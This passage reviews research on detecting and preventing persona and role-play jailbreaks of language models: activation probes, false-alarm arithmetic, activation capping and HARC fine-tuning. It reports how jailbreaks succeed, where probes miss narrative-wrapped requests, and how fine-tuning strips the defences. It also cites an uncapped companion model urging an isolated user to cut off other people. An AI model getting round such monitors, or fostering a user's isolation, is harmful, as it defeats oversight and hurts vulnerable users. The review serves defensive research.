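*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) flags a prompt only when it scores above a threshold on two concepts. The "toxic concept" is the main difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak concept" is the main difference between its activations on jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. In principle, this means JBShield doesn't flag a novelist's prompt, which isn't toxic, or a plain harmful request, which isn't a jailbreak.

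The detector JBShield had an average accuracy of 0.95 across five open models and nine kinds of attack. On Mistral 7B, calibrated on 30 examples of each kind of prompt, it scored 0.97 on AutoDAN, an automated attack that uses role-play, and 0.84 on jailbreaks that users had shared on social media. When Zhang and colleagues translated AutoDAN's jailbreak concept into words, they got "character" and "persona", so the detector was probably responding to the role-play itself.

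This makes harmless role-play an important test, but the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The researchers also drew the calibration prompts at random from the same data as the test prompts, so the 0.95 doesn't show how well JBShield handles a new kind of attack.

A later study, *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026), suggests that JBShield is much less accurate on rewritten jailbreaks. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite a set of jailbreaks, either keeping a prompt's goal and changing its framing or keeping the framing and changing the goal. On four models, JBShield's accuracy was 0.77 to 0.91 on the original jailbreaks and 0.60 to 0.75 on the expanded collection. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method and accuracy depends on the mix of prompts.

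Their own detector, FrameShield, uses a small network trained to split an activation into one vector for the goal and another for the framing. It then measures how unusual the framing vector is compared with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. The better of its two versions had an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.94 across eight models, although its training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

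The separation was far from complete. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 18% of the variance in the framing vector, and the framing explained only 22%. Even with perfect separation, a detector that ignores the goal couldn't distinguish a novelist's villain from an attacker's if the framing were the same.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (February 2026), Kadali and Papalexakis trained classifiers on the activations of eight models. They used tensor decomposition to reduce each prompt's activations to 20 numbers per layer. These numbers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in every model, even in early layers.

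Three of the eight models, including GPT-J, were base models, which have no trained Assistant persona to leave. The classifier must have detected something else in them, perhaps the kind of text that jailbreaks contain. Separation in early layers fits this explanation, since representations in those layers closely reflect the wording of the input. Kadali and Papalexakis don't describe a control group of harmless role-play, which would have helped to test this explanation.

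The study's data also limit what it shows about new attacks. The training prompts came from a public jailbreak dataset. The test set of 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts came from the same collection that supplied that dataset's jailbreaks. Both sources consist mostly of persona overrides, role-play and similar instructions.

The study's most prominent figures, 78% and 94%, measure the results of an intervention, not detection. Kadali and Papalexakis ran the test prompts through a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusal training, skipping any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of the 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent answers as successes, and left 94 of the 100 harmless answers intact. Most of the 22 failures were persona or role-play prompts, but many of the test prompts were too, so this doesn't show that persona attacks were harder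 to stop.

### The Assistant Axis as a monitor

The Assistant Axis measures persona more directly than any of these detectors. A developer could track the projection onto this axis as the model answers and raise an alarm when it falls too low. The main problem is that distance from the Assistant had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with harmful answers in the next turn.

If a conversation's distance from the Assistant and its harmfulness followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.45, about 29% of the conversations in the furthest tenth would also be in the most harmful tenth. That is almost three times the rate expected by chance, but if a monitor flagged the whole furthest tenth, about 71% of its alarms would be false.

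Personas close to the Assistant rarely complied with harmful requests, so the axis should be better at ruling out attacks than at identifying them. A monitor could skip further checks when a conversation's projection onto the axis is high, but it would then miss cases like Qwen's answers about fake passports.

The axis would be more useful combined with a measure of harm, since the novelist's villain would then trigger only one of the two.

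### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles one million chats, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 chats. That gives 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of chats are attacks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

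$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

This problem doesn't show up in tests with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. With 1,000 of each, the same detector would produce 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct.

Harmless role-play that resembles the attacks lowers the share of alarms that are real. Suppose that 50,000 of the harmless chats are role-play, and that the detector flags 20% of these and 1% of the rest. The false alarms rise to 10,000 + 9,490 = 19,490, and only 4.6% of all alarms are real. About half of the false alarms come from role-play, although it makes up only 5% of the harmless chats. If the detector responded to role-play itself and flagged 95% of it, the share of real alarms would fall to 1.6%.

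FrameShield's threshold would have a similar effect. Farzam and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile, so that about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts exceed it. In the example, that would mean almost 50,000 false alarms, not counting any extra ones from fiction.

Harmless requests that resemble attacks can trigger far more false alarms than ordinary ones, though the evidence from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini concerns cybersecurity questions rather than role-play. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and 11.5% of longer conversations on such subjects. These errors occurred even though the training data included both kinds of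 look-alike, so adding harmless role-play to a detector's training data might reduce its false alarms without eliminating them.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as the rate on look-alike requests. They consider occasional false alarms on the look-alikes acceptable. That choice would be harder to justify on a service where many people use role-play for entertainment or writing.

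### Probes in deployed systems

Google has deployed probes in Gemini that were informed by this research. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic tested on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies' probes target particular kinds of harm rather than a change of persona, so they don't need to flag every villainous character.

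Probes are attractive for detecting persona shifts because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion to run a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

Because probes use little compute, they can also screen chats and pass suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute, instead of blocking them. This makes false alarms easier to tolerate. Anthropic tested this arrangement in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real traffic without controlling the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the combined system would have refused 0.05%. Some of the refused traffic may have been real attacks, so at most 0.05% of all traffic would have been refused wrongly.

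In the invented example, suppose a second classifier confirms 95% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones. About 902 true alarms and 200 false ones remain, so 82% are now real. This works only if the two detectors tend to make different mistakes, because the second check adds little when the same fictional villain triggers both. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between their probe's scores and an external classifier's than between the scores of two external classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier make somewhat different errors. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so look-alikes were a problem here too.

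How well a probe detects unfamiliar attacks depends heavily on the attack. Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe on known jailbreak methods that were absent from its training data, and it missed only 2.4% of these prompts. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide harmful requests inside narratives, and the probe missed 42.5% of those that produced harmful answers. Narratives are closer to role-play than most of the known methods are, so the second figure is probably more relevant to persona attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 20.7%, so at least some of the attacks the probe missed were detectable from the text.

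A probe's accuracy also depends on how it combines the scores of individual tokens. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. If 10 consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the overall average is −0.94, but the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens is 5. A simple averaging probe missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, while the selected probe, which uses that highest 10-token average, missed 3.0%. However, a long harmless text has many chances to produce a high score, and one probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts.

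A probe can also become less reliable when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates can change the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, even when the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If an update raises every prompt's score by 0.5, the ranking stays the same, but about 3.4% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm.

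The paper recommends estimating the false-alarm rate after each update, using a trusted set of harmless prompts. That set would have to include role-play to protect role-players from false alarms.

Probes can make attacks harder, but on their own they do not reliably stop attackers who adapt to them.

### Before the answer or during it

Latent Guard, JBShield and Google's probes classify the prompt, so they can block an answer before the model starts writing it. But they must distinguish a novelist from an attacker by the request alone, and a role-play prompt can leave it unclear what the character will say.

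Monitoring the answer removes some of that uncertainty. The answer stays harmless if the villain only threatens the hero, but harm becomes easier to detect once he begins to give working instructions. Monitoring also helps with answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Anthropic's probe works during the answer, as would a monitor based on the Assistant Axis.

Training a probe for this is harder because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two stories begin identically and only one turns into instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the tokens to which the probe assigned the highest probability of harm, so harmless openings had little effect on training.

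They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word would not trigger the detector. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −1, the average is about −0.3, which is below a threshold of zero. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks at the same refusal rate.

Some evidence suggests that a detector should read the answer together with the prompt. In Anthropic's tests, people trying to break the system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries when one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer alone. When a single classifier read both, they found 2 in about 226,000. Two cases are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and the classifiers were separate language models rather than probes. But context should matter for persona attacks too, because a character's answer may depend on details that appear only in the prompt.

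When a detector monitors an answer as the model writes it, the smoothing that prevents false alarms necessarily delays real ones too. If the service displays the text immediately, a user may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the detector stops it.

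## Holding a model in its default persona

A monitor based on the Assistant Axis raises an alarm only after a model has moved away from its default persona. Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent this movement with a method they call *activation capping*, which sets a floor for the activations' projection onto the axis and raises any projection that falls below it.

### How the cap works

Let $v$ be the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the floor. The edit is

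$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose the floor is 5. If an activation's projection is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change.

Constant steering adds the same amount to every token, while the cap raises only the tokens below the floor, and only up to the floor. With a floor of 5, the cap would raise tokens at 2 and −4 to 5 and leave a token at 7 unchanged. Steering by 3 would also raise the 2 to 5, but it would raise the 7 to 10 and the −4 only to −1.

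Both edits change activations only along the axis. In the earlier two-number example, where the second number separates good from evil, a floor of 4 would move the angel from (1, −2) to (4, −2) and the demon from (1, 2) to (4, 2). The demon would be as malicious as before. Capping can therefore reduce harm only if later computation responds to closeness to the Assistant, or if some of the malice in real activations lies along the axis.

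### Choosing the floor and the layers

To set the floor, Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of the answers they had used to build the axis. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving abilities. They note that it is close to the Assistant's average projection. They presumably counted percentiles down from the Assistant end, since most of the answers were role-play and the Assistant is near the top of the range.

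If normal answers vary evenly around the Assistant's average, about half of them fall below it. A cap that uses this average as its floor therefore also edits a model that is behaving normally, though usually by a small amount.

Capping a single layer wasn't enough to be useful, so the researchers capped several adjacent layers at once. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen 3 32B and blocks of 8, 16 and 24 in Llama 3.3 70B, at various depths. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

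### How much harm the cap removes

With these settings, the number of harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Lu and colleagues found no loss of performance on samples from four benchmarks: IFEval (541 instruction-following problems), MMLU Pro (1,400 general-knowledge problems), GSM8K (1,000 maths problems) and EQ-Bench (171 problems on emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken softer skills, but a modest loss would be hard to detect with only 171 problems.

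The 60% reduction is relative, so with uncapped success rates of 65.3% to 88.5%, it would still leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful, compared with under 5% without a persona. The cap helps substantially, but it doesn't bring the models close to their ordinary level of safety.

The remaining harm also suggests that distance from the Assistant may not fully explain these attacks. Some of that harm may come from properties of the character that the axis doesn't capture, or from the instructions that accompany it. The persona may also act through layers that the cap doesn't cover.

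Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well they reduced persona jailbreaks from this same dataset, so the headline figure doesn't measure performance on new attacks. Sampling luck probably contributed little to that figure. With 1,100 independent prompts, a harmful rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, although shared personas would make the true error somewhat larger. It is less certain whether the settings would work against other kinds of prompts, such as wrappers that rely mainly on the scenario and response instructions.

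Independent replications so far appear to cover the Assistant Axis but not the cap. They give some reason to expect that the cap may work less well in other languages. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's Chinese Assistant Axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any language with plentiful training text. Raising a Chinese answer by one unit along the English axis would move it only 0.62 units along the Chinese axis.

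One explanation they offer is that Qwen's Chinese persona is partly defined by rule-following, since Qwen 3 models decline or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese even though they retain the relevant knowledge. If that is right, a cap built from Chinese answers could also reinforce these refusals and false answers, because it holds the model to its default persona, whatever that persona's flaws.

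### The insider-trading conversation with the cap on

Lu and colleagues replayed the user messages from the insider-trading conversation with the cap on. Qwen still played the information broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused outright. Its projection no longer dropped at the start.

The researchers measured the projection at the middle layer, around layer 32, but the cap acts on layers 46 to 53. Editing a later layer can affect an earlier one only through the words the model writes, which it then processes as input. The projection therefore stayed higher because the cap changed Qwen's answers. This is weak evidence that the cap restored a persona, because lawful trading advice would probably project close to the Assistant anyway.

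### What the cap could cost fiction and companionship

The model withheld the harmful help but kept playing the broker, which is encouraging for people who want role-play. However, this is one conversation, and a broker who gives advice is fairly close to a consultant. Poets and pirates are much less like Qwen's Assistant, so the cap would have to move them further.

In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that lowered the projection most. Capping would therefore intervene in some ordinary creative writing, where the user has asked for a voice other than the Assistant's.

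The four benchmarks don't measure this drawback. *Too Good to be Bad* tested models on characters across the moral spectrum and found that a model's general conversational ability did not reliably predict how well it played villains. Good scores on IFEval or EQ-Bench therefore give a novelist little assurance that a capped model will play villains well. Models already portray villains less faithfully than heroes, and a cap might widen the gap.

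For companion chatbots, the evidence is mixed. Without the cap, Qwen promised to be with an increasingly isolated simulated user forever and encouraged the user to withdraw from other people. With the cap, it stayed supportive but suggested connecting with others. That is better for this user, though Lu and colleagues don't claim the capped answers were the best possible. Someone who enjoys talking to a consistent fictional friend might find the cap intrusive, and these conversations don't test that.

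A direct test would have a model play the same villain in two tasks, a harmless scene and a request for dangerous instructions, and run both with and without the cap. Raters could score the portrayal in the scene, while a separate judge scored the instructions for harmful content. A good defence would lower the harm score and leave the portrayal score unchanged.

### Training refusal to accompany harm

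A developer could also let the persona change and try to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Qin and colleagues, who describe role-play jailbreaks as cases where the model recognises harm but complies anyway, propose a defence based on moral disengagement. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model to close a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing.

Chua and colleagues first measured the effects of three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Before the answer began, successful DAN prompts, which use a persona, left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR did the reverse, and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code, suppressed both. During the answer, the harmfulness signal was strong for DAN and PAIR and moderate for CodeAttack. They conclude that models recognise harmful content as they write it. But they computed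 the harmfulness direction for this second measurement by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, so a high reading may show little more than that the text is harmful.

HARC trains small matrices added to the model, using a penalty on each harmful request:

$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the activation's cosine similarity to the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ is its similarity to the refusal direction at the template token that follows. On harmful requests, both should reach the margin $m$. If the margin were 0.5, a harmful request with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would get a penalty of 0 + 0.4, which training could reduce only by strengthening the refusal signal. On harmless requests, any positive value of either signal adds to the penalty.

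A second penalty applies the same rule to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch attacks that hide the harm until the model starts writing. Other terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the originals.

The name, short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling", somewhat overstates what the formula does. Each term in the penalty raises one signal separately, and nothing makes refusal depend on harm. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises indirectly during training. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers.

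The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with RepBend, another method that reshapes activations. Attack success is the average over PAIR, persuasion, DeepInception and CodeAttack. XSTest measures refusal of harmless requests, and the last column averages five capability benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Attack success | XSTest refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
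| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| | RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1% |
| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| | RepBend | 1.9% | 100% | 46.2% |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

The methods that blocked more attacks than HARC also refused far more harmless requests. HARC's trade-off is impressive given that Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusal in Gemma only by making it refuse most harmless requests too.

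The evidence on persona attacks is less direct than the table suggests. The success rates cover four attacks, and DAN is not one of them. The nearest is DeepInception, which uses nested stories. Its success rate fell from 24.5% to 1.0% on Llama and from 63.7% to 1.0% on Qwen. After training, DAN prompts produced activations like those of plain harmful requests. But HARC trains those same signals, so this doesn't show how often the model would refuse.

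HARC also needs a harm signal to strengthen. CodeAttack provides almost none, and HARC reduced its success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. HARC should work well against a role-play wrapper that leaves the harm signal intact, but one that reframes the request could get through as CodeAttack does.

### Attackers who adapt

No published study has tested capping or HARC against attackers who design their prompts around the defence. This is a serious gap, because testing only with fixed attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), fixed jailbreak templates worked on the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B only 12.2% of the time, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against that model succeeded 94% of the time.

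The paper's own defense, which trains for consistent activations, reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate to 1% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 100% to 0% on Qwen 3 8B. It was less effective on Gemma 4 E4B, where the adaptive attacker still succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 11.2% for fixed templates. The near-zero rates may partly reflect how such attackers learn, since reinforcement learning gets little signal if no early attempt succeeds. Still, this is a harder test than any applied to capping or HARC.

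### Training a more stable character

Some developers now train the default persona to resist change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, an AI developer, made its model's identity as an AI assistant an "invariant", second in priority only to safety. Reflection fine-tuned the model on examples of the identity, half with its own system prompt and half with a generic one. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic questions about the identity and adversarial attempts to alter it, and a judge scored the answers.

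This training rewards a model for describing itself correctly, which may not be the same as making it harmless. A model could keep saying it is Beam while giving dangerous help, or call itself a detective and still refuse to give it. A judge that scores identity therefore can't measure whether identity training reduces harmful compliance under role-play.

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on a character's values. They had Qwen3-Max write a profile of an honest, kind and principled fictional person. A language model then answered questions in that character, and the researchers fine-tuned other models on the answers. The questions came mainly from personality tests and the World Values Survey, with a small number of jailbreak prompts to refuse.

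They justify the questionnaires with Bayes' rule, where $R$ is a role, $Q$ a question and $A$ an answer:

$$P(R \mid Q, A) = \frac{P(A \mid Q, R)\,P(R)}{P(A \mid Q)}$$

Suppose two roles are equally likely, and the safe one would give a certain answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. That answer raises the probability of the safe role from 50% to 80%. A factual question that both roles answer identically leaves the probability at 50%, so it teaches the model little about which role to play. Persona selection describes post-training in much the same way, but here the idea is used deliberately to choose training data.

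Pang and colleagues report that their method produced fewer refusals of harmless requests than ordinary refusal training and better resistance to unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. Their models also held up better when an attacker wrote the beginning of the answer, which suggests that safety depended less on a stock opening. The gains were substantial in most of the four base models they tested, but the method helped the two models that already had instruction training, which are closer to the ones people use, only in some settings.

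*Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) aims to keep a model equally safe whatever persona the prompt assigns, using adversarial self-play, in which models train against each other. This suits legitimate role-play better than a fixed persona does, because the model can still change character. The paper's evaluation template isolates the persona by putting it and the harmful question in separate fields. But real wrappers also include scenarios and detailed response instructions, which contributed more to harmful compliance than the persona did in the eight-way experiment.

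### What each remedy preserves and who can use it

Most of these methods require control of the model, so a customer who can only send prompts has fewer options. *ContextEcho* reports that inserting a short "anchor" text once largely restored the Assistant's tone in frontier models that had drifted during long coding sessions. But in one test of whether models followed formatting rules, the anchor worked no better than a similarly structured text that didn't mention a persona. The anchor may be a useful reminder of tone, but it hasn't been tested as a defence against jailbreaks.

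| Method | What it tries to preserve | Access needed | Checks on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | A minimum closeness to the Assistant | Activations, while the model runs | Four capability benchmarks |
| HARC | Refusal of requests with a harm signal | Weights, for training | Two over-refusal and five capability benchmarks |
| Safe-role training | The values of a chosen character | Weights, for training | Over-refusal and general capability |
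| Text anchor | The Assistant's tone | Prompts only | Formatting tasks in coding sessions |

Capping and training protect mainly the models that a developer hosts. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the cap, and Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke HARC. They think HARC's narrow effect on activations, which helps preserve the model's abilities, also makes it easier to undo.

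Developers of a hosted model can adjust capping for each service, which gives it a practical advantage over training. A fiction platform could use a lower floor than a banking assistant with the same model. However, Lu and colleagues describe using the method in production as an open problem.
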